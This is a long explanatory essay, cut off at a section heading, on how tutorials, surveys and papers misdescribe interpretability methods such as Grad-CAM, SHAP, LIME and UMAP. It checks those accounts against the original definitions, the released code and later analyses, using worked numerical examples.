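# How secondhand descriptions of interpretability methods drift from what the methods do

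## Interpretability methods and the ways a description of them can be wrong

Interpretability methods are procedures that produce a human-readable account of what a trained machine-learning model relies on or represents. A radiologist might use one to see which part of a scan led a model to a diagnosis, and a bank might use one to list the facts behind a refused loan. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), the subject became a formal research field with a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The "right to explanation" in the European Union's data-protection law of the same year gave companies a legal reason to take part. Researchers still use "interpretability" and "explainability" without consistent definitions, so two careful writers can disagree about a method just because they define the words differently.

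Many people learn interpretability methods from a tutorial, a survey, a blog post, a talk or a chatbot's summary. These are secondhand descriptions, meaning any account of a method other than the one its authors give in the original paper, code or documentation. What people say about a method or an experiment can drift, or change as it passes from source to source. Some drift is an improvement, but some leaves readers with a misdescription, a statement that contradicts the method's definition, its code or the original evidence.

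### What the methods work on

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets by working through many examples. For example, a model might estimate the nightly price of a holiday flat from its number of bedrooms, number of reviews and review score. These inputs are called features. In a photograph the features are pixels, and in a text they are often words. The model's estimate is its prediction, and the price the flat actually rents for is the outcome. The prediction and the outcome may depend on the features in different ways.

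A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one number changes slightly. If a slightly better review score sharply raises a model's estimate, the gradient for review score is large. In a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, engineers can take gradients for the numbers inside the network as well as for its input features.

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one model output. For the flat, the scores might be +$30 for the second bedroom and -$12 for the poor reviews. Visualization methods such as t-SNE and UMAP turn a long table of numbers into a two-dimensional map. The map is interpretability work when the numbers come from inside a model, but not when they are raw measurements, such as gene activity in cells, because then there is no model to interpret.

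Five popular methods, in a sentence each:

- Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* (2016) by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, makes a coarse heatmap over an image by adding up a network's internal grids of activity, each weighted by its average gradient for one class.
- LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, blanks out random subsets of an input's parts, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear formula whose weights serve as scores.
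- SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) by Lundberg and Lee, divides the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features.
- t-SNE, from *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) by van der Maaten and Hinton, gives each data point a place on a two- or three-dimensional map so that close neighbours in the data tend to stay close.
- UMAP, from *UMAP* (2018) by McInnes, Healy and Melville, makes the same sort of map, starting from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours.

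### Three standards, and what to do when they disagree

Readers can check a description of a method against the definition in the original paper, the code the authors released, and later mathematical analysis. The paper defines what the authors proposed, the code shows what actually ran, and later analysis shows what a reader may conclude from the output, which sometimes contradicts the authors' expectations.

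*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases, from 72 papers, in which the code does not faithfully reproduce the method described in the text. In 55% of them, the code does something different from what the paper describes; in the rest, either the paper leaves out a critical component or the code lacks a step. In one paper, for instance, a network rescales and shifts its internal values, but the code restricts both the scale and the shift to the range from 0 to 1, which the text never mentions. *SciCoQA* lists several causes: the writer and the programmer may be different people, someone may have simplified the text for readability, or late changes to the code may never have reached the manuscript. The cases come from complaints on GitHub and from replication reports, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. The best of the 22 language models tested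 found 46.7% of the real cases, too few to rely on for this check, though stronger models have come out since.

SHAP scores a feature by estimating what the model would predict without it, which requires replacing the feature's value. Lundberg and Lee define the score using replacement values that usually occur alongside the values of the remaining features. That is hard to calculate, so they approximate it by drawing replacements from the whole dataset, as if the features were independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Their example is a model that uses only the first of two inputs, which always have the same value. The published definition gives the unused input a nonzero score, while the approximation gives it zero. Other researchers had meanwhile tried to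 improve SHAP by following the definition more closely, which by their argument made it worse.

Later papers still disagreed about which version to use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, says the choice depends on the application, while *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues against using the published version at all. The dispute matters only when features are correlated, because otherwise both versions give the same scores.

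UMAP's software does not minimize the quantity given in the original paper by McInnes and colleagues. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what the released code minimizes and found that the force pushing dissimilar points apart is drastically weaker than the published one. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) confirms the difference. A writer who relies on the original paper will therefore misdescribe maps made with the standard software. A secondhand source, the tutorial *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021), is a better guide here because it gives both the published quantity and the one the code effectively minimizes.

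A checker has to decide what a sentence is about before choosing a standard to check it against. If the sentence describes a method as proposed, the standard is the paper. If it describes a particular heatmap, score or map, the standard is the code that produced it, including who wrote that code and which version was used. Janzing and colleagues note that the SHAP developers have since changed one component of their package, and some of the repositories that Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined are other people's rewrites. If the sentence says what an output means, later analysis should carry the most weight, as far as its assumptions fit the case. A careful writer names the standard they are using and reports where the analysts still disagree.

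### Four kinds of error

A description can get the steps of a method's computation wrong. For example, *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes LIME as removing words from a text and putting them back "one by one", but Ribeiro and colleagues sample random subsets of the words.

A mistake about the object means confusing the model with the world. A model-level claim is about how a model's predictions depend on its inputs, while a data-level claim is about how the real outcome depends on them. "SHAP shows which smartphone features customers prefer" is a data-level claim based on a model-level score. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) cites a published paper that interprets its scores this way.

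Other errors concern what researchers did or found in the original experiment. LIME's best-known demonstration involves a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A retelling is wrong if it says this surprised the people who built the classifier, because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad one.

The remaining kind of error misstates the strength or scope of the evidence, usually by keeping a finding and dropping its conditions. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) says without qualification that UMAP "better preserves global structures" than t-SNE. Damrich and Hamprecht report that Kobak and Linderman traced this advantage to UMAP's more informative starting positions and showed that t-SNE captures more of the global structure when it starts similarly.

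### Misdescription, misuse and flaws in the method

A paper can describe a method correctly and still misuse it, which means applying it to a question that its output cannot answer. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, and found that about 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about the underlying data. Some of these papers may define SHAP correctly but then misuse its scores, for example to explain why customers leave, when the scores only explain why a model predicted that they would.

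The scores are sometimes right about the world. Wang and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true relationships, and the explanations often looked accurate on average. Some were still far off, even when the model predicted well, mainly because features were correlated. A researcher with real data usually cannot tell whether the explanations are accurate.

Sometimes the method itself is at fault. Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights parts of an image that the model did not use, because it averages gradients. This is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, as opposed to looking plausible. A good tutorial would mention this problem but could not fix it.

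Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, would object to the word "flaw". They argue that explanations have to be simple, so each method captures one aspect of a model and neglects others, and methods "describe the formal aspects they describe". When someone tricks SHAP or LIME into a misleading output, Freiesleben and König conclude that such outputs are very hard to interpret. This seems right about a bare number with no stated purpose. But they also insist that every method should serve a purpose, and a method with a stated purpose can fail at it. Selvaraju and colleagues offered Grad-CAM as a map of the regions that matter for a prediction, so given that purpose, highlighting regions the model did not use is a flaw.

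*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) divides the failures more finely, into four modes. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions "predictive" of social emotions. Three of the modes concern the analysis: unstable estimates, explanations that fit the system poorly, and incompatible explanations that fit equally well. The fourth is "estimand/claim mismatch", in which researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. This can happen even when the method is sound and the textbook describes it accurately. For example, researchers might find that they can read a concept off a network's internal numbers, and then report that the network computes it.

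A rough way to tell misdescription, misuse and flaws in a method apart is to imagine correcting the description. If that removes the problem, the method was misdescribed. If the description was already accurate but someone used the output to answer a question the method wasn't designed for, the method was misused. If the method was designed for that question and its output still misleads, the method is flawed. Real cases mix these problems. For example, a wrong description of what SHAP scores mean can easily lead people to misuse them.

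### When a simplification is harmless

Every one-sentence account of a method leaves something out. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely and deliberately distort things, which philosophers call idealization, and that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth. A better test of a description than whether it is inaccurate is whether a reader who believed it would make a different choice than they would with an accurate one.

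Suppose a blog post describes a Grad-CAM heatmap but omits that, for some common networks, the heatmap is computed as a 14-by-14 grid and then enlarged to fit the picture. The omission probably won't mislead a reader who wants to know whether a classifier responded to the dog or to the sofa behind it. But it is an error for a doctor who uses the heatmap to trace the edge of a tumour, because knowing how coarse the grid is would change the doctor's conclusion.

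The "one by one" account of LIME is similarly harmless to someone who only needs to know that the method tests a model by deleting words, but it would mislead a programmer who built the tool from it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a simpler method that removes features one at a time, and it did badly on decision trees because changing a single feature often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME recovered over 90% of the features that the models used.

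Baumgärtner and Gurevych make a similar distinction for code. They count a change to the scientific logic, but not a small term that programmers add to a denominator to keep a calculation stable.

The same sentence can therefore be accurate enough for one reader but not for another, and a critic who calls it an error should say which decision it would change. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly values an explanation by how much it improves a decision, and reanalyzes two experiments on that basis. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews, but when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations mostly offered little beyond what they could already work out.

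### Errors that begin with the authors

An error in a secondhand description may come from the original paper. Many people write that Grad-CAM shows where a model "looks", and they could have got this from Selvaraju and colleagues, who wrote in a figure caption that the heatmap represents "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". Draelos and Carin's analysis contradicts the caption, but a blogger who copied it quoted the paper accurately.

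Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP can mislead readers more subtly. One caption first describes a SHAP value as "the change in the expected model prediction when conditioning on that feature", then explains that the diagram shows only one order of adding the features and that the actual values average over all possible orders. Anyone who stops after the first sentence will describe a different calculation. Van der Maaten and Hinton's abstract on t-SNE describes a map that reveals "structure at many different scales", a broad claim that later writers could repeat.

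Researchers may fairly often overstate what their own methods do. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, complain that researchers "often proclaim interpretability axiomatically without evaluation". One assumption they challenged was that any explanation is better than none. They showed 796 online participants feature scores for pairs of models that predict Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. People who saw SHAP scores chose correctly 61.6% of the time, against 54.8% for people who saw random scores. People who saw the weights of either of two simple models that many researchers regard as self-explanatory did no better than those who saw random scores, choosing correctly 50.9% and 54.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues admit that the result may not carry over to other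 tasks.

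## Checking a description of an image heatmap: Grad-CAM

People often describe Grad-CAM as a heatmap of "where the model looks". To check that description, a reader needs to know which numbers the colours stand for and whether a bright patch means the model used that part of the picture.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that are high where the input matches the filter's pattern. Later filters work on the feature maps of earlier ones, so the last convolutional layer tends to respond to object parts, such as ears or wheels. The remaining layers turn these last feature maps into one score per class.

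The procedure of Selvaraju and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose a class, such as "tiger cat", and run the image through the network to get the score for that class.
2. For every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer, compute the score's gradient for that cell's activation.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of each feature map. The average is the weight of that map.
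4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero (an operation called ReLU).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture as colours.

In symbols, y is the score, Aₖ is feature map number k, and Z is the number of cells in a map:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), adding over all cells (i, j)

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖ · Aₖ), adding over all feature maps k

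The averaging in step 3 discards information about location. A high activation in the top left corner may raise the network's score for "cat" while the same activation in the bottom right lowers it, but Grad-CAM gives both cells the same weight.

The idea of one weight per map comes from class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2016. CAM needs a network that averages each feature map down to a single number and feeds those numbers into one final layer, so the network has only one weight per map for each class. CAM uses that weight. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM on these networks, up to a constant factor. They also used the averaged gradient on other networks, where different cells of the same map can affect the score differently.

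### A small example

Suppose a network has a single two-by-two feature map and computes its score by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the products. The gradient at each cell is then that cell's weight.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Top right | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
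| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is −4 + 5 = 1. The average gradient is (−1 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by 1 and returns the feature map unchanged. The brightest cell is the top left one, which is the only cell that lowered the score. Setting it to 0 would raise the score from 1 to 5. Someone who reads the heatmap as "where the model looks" would think the top left corner was the main reason for the prediction.

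Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient. This gives −4 and 5 in the top row and zeros below, which are the actual contributions. After ReLU, only the top right cell is bright.

### The proof and its condition

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM always behaves this way on networks that end in one fully connected layer, in which every input feeds into every output. In such a network, the score for a class is a weighted sum of all the activations in the last convolutional layer, plus a constant. The gradient at each cell is its weight in that sum, so multiplying the activation by the gradient gives exactly what the cell added to the score. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average, so its cells don't add up to the score.

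Neither method comes with a guarantee in a network that ends in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their experiments. In networks that average each feature map before the final layer, all the gradients within a map are equal, so averaging them changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin list the popular ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this kind, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) derives the same result for the last block of a ResNet.

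Critics of Grad-CAM can therefore get it wrong as well. The objection that "Grad-CAM highlights regions the model didn't use" doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet heatmap, at least if the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer. A checker has to find out which network and layer produced the heatmap.

Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from a ResNet and a DenseNet, since Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would otherwise have produced the same heatmaps. They ran both methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and measured how far each heatmap was from the locations the network used. HiResCAM scored 0 for every class, while Grad-CAM's average ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's zeros follow from the proof, so the useful result is that Grad-CAM's departures from the network's calculation also occur on real photographs.

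Online workers also compared 250 pairs of heatmaps. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's highlight larger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's larger 14% of the time. For most classes, they also found Grad-CAM's highlights smoother and more focused on the object. This is a little worrying, because a smooth patch that covers the whole dog probably looks like a better explanation to most people, even when it less accurately shows what the network calculated.

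In a few chest scans where the network had detected lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who trusted Grad-CAM might have rejected a model that was using the right organ. Draelos and Carin chose these scans as illustrations, so the scans don't show how often the two methods differ in this way.

### Bright patches on pixels that cannot matter

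In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built networks in which part of the image provably could not affect the output, and checked whether the heatmaps stayed dark in that part.

The theorem is about a simple network with one convolutional layer, a step that shrinks the feature maps, and one final layer. The final weights that connect to the lower half of the feature maps are zero, and the other weights are drawn at random. If the network has V > 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any location, including in the lower half, is at least (V − 20)/√V, times a positive constant, times the overall brightness of the image patch there. So Grad-CAM is expected to highlight any part of the image that has some content, whether or not the network can use it.

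Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only untrained networks with a single final layer. To find out whether training removes the problem, they trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They blocked the connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last grid. Each cell in that grid draws on a wide patch of the image, so some pixels in the lower part could still influence the output through cells higher up. Only the bottom 24% of the image, which they call the dead zone, could not influence it at all. The network still worked reasonably well, with the right answer among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without the block.

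They then made two sets of 100 images, one of spliced photographs and one of AI-generated pictures. Each image showed two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower animal mostly in the dead zone. Their measure compares the heatmap's strength in the dead zone with its strength over the whole image (both calculated as the square root of the summed squares), on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is correct. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the spliced photographs and 21.6 on the generated pictures. Six other methods of the same family scored between 18.5 and 55.8. An evenly bright heatmap would score about 49, so Grad-CAM's heat was concentrated in the part of the image that the network could use, but it still put noticeable heat on an animal that had no effect on the prediction.

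HiResCAM scored 0 on both sets because the block makes every gradient in the lower rows zero. Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't explain this result, since the network has several fully connected layers. But HiResCAM also went blank over 61% of the image, far more than the 24% in the dead zone, so more than a third of the image's pixels could affect the prediction but could never light up. The description "HiResCAM shows where the model looks" would also be wrong, because each cell of the grid summarizes a much larger patch of the image than the square it colours.

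### How the wording travels

Selvaraju and colleagues cautiously describe Grad-CAM in their abstract as a "coarse localization map" of the regions that are important for predicting a concept. They are less cautious in the caption of their overview figure, where they refer to where the model "has to look", and in their account of an experiment on gender bias, where they write that one model "was looking at the face of the person" to decide whether someone was a nurse. A reader who skims the figures will come away with the idea that the model "looks" at parts of an image, and may miss that the map is coarse.

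The metaphor of looking leaves out the class: a person looks at one place at a time, but Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for each class requested, including classes to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and gave both animals practically zero. Grad-CAM still located the dog and the cat when they requested heatmaps for those classes. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a heatmap highlighting the dog is no evidence that the network's answer was "dog".

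The metaphor also suggests that the heatmap shows what the model noticed. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a coarse heatmap can locate a cat without showing why the network called it a tiger cat. The cat's stripes, ears and outline may all lie under the same bright patch.

Current descriptions repeat the metaphor and add new errors. Davies Meyer's *Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping)*, a glossary entry for marketing teams updated in 2026, describes the result as "a heatmap showing where the model 'looks.'" The quotation marks around "looks" suggest that the writer knew it was a figure of speech. The entry then makes a less excusable claim, that a skin cancer detector's heatmap shows "whether the model actually analyzes the mole". This overstates the evidence, and a developer who believed this claim might approve a detector because its heatmaps highlighted the mole in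 a few images. The entry reads like a template with the method's name inserted, since it also credits Grad-CAM with powering customer-support chatbots, which makes no sense for a method that produces heatmaps of images.

The introduction to the Grad-CAM chapter of the interactive tutorial *Learn ML Visualized* describes the calculation incorrectly. It says that Grad-CAM reweights the feature map by "how much each of its cells actually mattered", which describes HiResCAM. The correct formula, a few lines later, averages the gradients over all the cells. A student who works through the tutorial's example will not notice the contradiction, because all 16 gradients are 0.5, so the average equals each of them.

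Lecture slides titled *GradCAM*, on the website of the Spanish research centre CIEMAT, list the steps correctly and warn that the heatmap is "not pixel-precise". But they say that ReLU keeps only features with "a positive influence on the class score". Grad-CAM applies ReLU after averaging the gradients and adding up the maps, so ReLU removes cells whose total is negative. In the two-by-two example above, the top left cell survives ReLU although its influence on the score is negative. This is another error about the calculation, probably not the lecturer's own, since Selvaraju and colleagues justify ReLU in almost the same words.

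Scholarly papers contain similar mistakes. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) says that Grad-CAM's weights correspond to the most influential part of the input, but each weight applies to a whole feature map and contains no information about location. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that standard CAM requires "no architectural modifications". That is true of Grad-CAM, which was invented because CAM needs a particular kind of network. The mistake may well have been harmless in their work, because their method computes its maps from the weights of the final classifier, as CAM does. But a programmer who relied on their description to apply CAM to VGG-16 would find that the network has no suitable weights.

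### What the sanity checks test

Even critics of Grad-CAM, including Draelos and Carin, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues, acknowledge that it passed a well-known set of "sanity checks". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for these heatmaps, also called saliency maps.

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labeled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap hardly changes in these tests, it cannot contain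 much information about what the network learned.

The heatmaps from some popular methods hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues report that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation produces finely detailed pictures, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies them by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

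Grad-CAM is easy to confuse with Guided Grad-CAM, the version tested in the main human studies by Selvaraju and colleagues. For example, people who saw Guided Grad-CAM pictures correctly named the object category 61.23% of the time, compared with 44.44% for Guided Backpropagation. But Guided Grad-CAM failed the sanity checks that Grad-CAM passed, so a writer who recommends "Grad-CAM" because it helped people in experiments and passed the sanity checks is combining the results of two methods.

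Whether Grad-CAM passed also depends on how you measure change. Under SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for a large ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues mention this in a figure caption, but in their list of main findings they say only that Grad-CAM passed.

A faithful heatmap needs some sensitivity to what the network has learned, since it otherwise couldn't explain the network, but that sensitivity isn't sufficient. In the two-by-two example, replacing the gradients with random ones that average −1 would turn the whole heatmap dark, so the heatmap does depend on the network. Yet with the original gradients, it highlighted the wrong cell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' blocked network shows in a realistic setting that a heatmap can be sensitive to the network without being faithful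 to it.

Adebayo and colleagues intended the tests to rule methods out, and described their paper as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Later authors have nevertheless treated a pass as confirmation that a method works. Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Abs-CAM*, conclude from a pass that their own heatmap method's output "can reflect the quality of model". *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Both statements overstate the evidence, since the test shows only that the heatmaps change when the model does.

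A better example is *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier for crop diseases. It describes the randomization test as a "model-sensitivity criterion" and tests faithfulness separately by hiding parts of the image.

### Objections to the checks

Researchers have since questioned whether the checks are fair even for ruling methods out. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the result depends on the images used. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may produce a heatmap that highlights it. A heatmap that stays the same after randomization may therefore reflect the images more than the method.

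Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, such as an espresso next to a baboon. Guided Backpropagation produced different heatmaps for trained and untrained networks on these pictures, and for the trained network it highlighted the right object. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a heatmap has to depend on the model, but they worry that so many methods pass with fairer pictures that the test no longer helps anyone choose between them.

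Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise does extremely well on the randomization test, because two patches of noise never look alike. A faithful heatmap should keep some of its original appearance. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, scrambling the layers above can't make the grass relevant. Some networks also have connections that skip over layers. Scrambling a skipped layer may barely change the output, so the heatmap shouldn't change much either.

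Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with one in which they blurred the regions that a heatmap highlighted and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the randomization test, clearly beat several gradient methods that do well on it. They recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether the heatmap responds to the model at all, and never to rank methods that pass. Failing the test is also limited evidence, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which argues that a failure doesn't show that a method is generally insensitive to the model's weights, because the result depends on how the method, the network and the task interact.

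### The case for a coarse aid

Grad-CAM still has a good record as a quick way to find roughly which part of an image to examine more closely. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it got only 82% of a gender-balanced test set right. The heatmaps were bright on faces and hairstyles, which led them to suspect that the network was using gender. They counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The count and the retraining provided most of the evidence that the network had been using gender.

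The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has a more controlled version. It adds a small marker to the corner of the training images so that a network learns to rely on it. The network then gets 98% of images right when the marker is present and 63% when it is absent. Grad-CAM exposes this shortcut. On images with the marker, the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the marked corner every time, but it rarely does for a network trained without the marker.

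On images without the marker, the brightest point still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time. The textbook says this supports Grad-CAM because the network still relies on the corner internally. That may be true, since a missing marker can also be informative, but it is hard to verify because nobody knows what the network used to classify those images.

Tests that hide parts of the image also give Grad-CAM some support. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared it with random maps and with Grad-CAM++, a later variant that drew tighter highlights around the fingers. Hiding each map's brightest areas first lowered the network's confidence fastest with Grad-CAM, and revealing them first restored it soonest. When the network received only the highlighted part of each image, its confidence dropped by an average of 97.4% with Grad-CAM++ and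 53.7% with Grad-CAM, so the tighter highlights were less faithful to what the network used. The loss of over half its confidence even with Grad-CAM suggests that the network was also using areas that the heatmap left dark, although some of the loss may come from showing it an unnatural, partly hidden picture.

The original evidence for faithfulness was also of this kind, and it was modest. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the effect on the score with the brightness of the heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 to 0.220 for three rival methods, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one version of their paper, they conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than "all existing methods", but in the December 2019 version they write only "prior methods". Because they compared Grad-CAM with only three methods, a description that quotes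 the stronger wording overstates the result.

Success at finding objects is even weaker evidence that a heatmap shows what the network used. In a test of whether the heatmap's brightest point lands on the right object, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and another method scored 60.30%. But Draelos and Carin argue that if a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tracks, and so would do badly on such a test. They found that Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM did, and suggested using Grad-CAM as a starting point for tracing objects. This advantage is uncertain, because HiResCAM located targets better than Grad-CAM in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, which used different networks and a different measure.

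The grid limits all such uses because each cell has one value, so no choice of weights can show detail smaller than a cell. *SVD-Fusion CAM* estimates that a target has to cover about four cells before the last layer can locate it reliably. In its experiments on photographs and brain scans, the threshold was between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. On a 14-by-14 grid, four cells are about 2% of the image. A tumour smaller than that could lie under a bright patch or beside one, depending on how it lines up with the grid.

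"Where the model looks" is often an adequate description of a Grad-CAM heatmap for a reader who wants to know whether a classifier responded to the dog or the sofa. If the reader is deciding whether to trust the model, it is safer to say that the heatmap shows, for one chosen class, roughly where the feature maps that on average raise the class's score outweigh those that lower it. This suggests which regions the network used but does not prove that it used them.

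## Checking a description of feature scores: SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME each turn one prediction into a list of scores, one per feature. Whether the scores correctly rank what mattered most depends on what they add up to and on how the software handles a feature it leaves out. Descriptions of both methods often get these points wrong.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP's formula comes from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount the winnings rise when they join. This amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is the average over every possible joining order.

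In SHAP the features are the players, and the model's expected prediction takes the place of the winnings. Write v(S) for the expected prediction given only the features in the set S, and n for the number of features. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], adding over all sets S that leave out i

The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in the expected prediction when feature i is added to S. With two features there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

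The scores add up to the prediction f(x), starting from a base value φ₀, which is the expected prediction given no features at all:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores of this additive form has three properties: the scores sum to the prediction, a feature that is absent from the input scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises that feature's contribution or leaves it the same. The proof takes v as given, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of v open and that the choice has consequences. A tutorial that presents SHAP scores as the one correct answer omits the condition that v has already been chosen.

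### The effect of removing a feature

Many people describe a SHAP score as the change in the prediction when you remove the feature. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two smoke sensors goes off, so f = x₁ OR x₂. Both sensors have gone off, and a missing sensor counts as 0.

| Sensors included | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing either sensor changes nothing, because the other still sets off the alarm. By the popular description, both scores should be 0, and a reader would conclude that neither sensor had anything to do with the alarm. SHAP gives each sensor 1/2, because whichever sensor is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, the other then adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orders.

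If the alarm instead needs both sensors, removing either one silences it. Each removal effect is then 1, and the two add up to 2, although the output is only 1. The SHAP scores are still 1/2 each, so a technician can't tell from them whether it is safe to disconnect a sensor for repairs.

The documentation of the SHAP software package contains a version of this error. Its page on KernelExplainer, a tool that works with any model, describes finding a feature's impact by marking the feature as missing, after which "the change in the model output is observed". This is acceptable shorthand for a single step, but KernelExplainer marks many combinations of features as missing and fits a regression to all the results. The same page correctly identifies the scores as Shapley values, so someone who reads all of it has a fair chance of understanding the method.

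SHAP keeps the model as it is and replaces the feature's value, but "removed" can also suggest that someone deletes the feature and trains a new model. An older technique, Shapley regression values, does retrain the model for every subset of features. The holiday flat's score of −$12 for poor reviews doesn't mean that a model trained without review scores would estimate $12 more, because that model might rely more heavily on the number of reviews.

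The popular description does give the right number for a linear model with independent features. If feature i has weight wᵢ, its score is wᵢ times the difference between its value and its average, whichever other features are present. The description may persist partly because it works in the simplest example people would try.

Lundberg and Lee themselves made an error in this simple case, and a tutorial that copies their formula will repeat it. They give the base value of a linear model as its constant term, but then the base value and the scores usually don't add up to the prediction. For example, if f = 2x + 1 and x averages 3, the prediction at x = 5 is 11 and the score for x is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. The base value therefore has to be 7, the average prediction, and not the constant term, 1.

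### Which part of SHAP is linear

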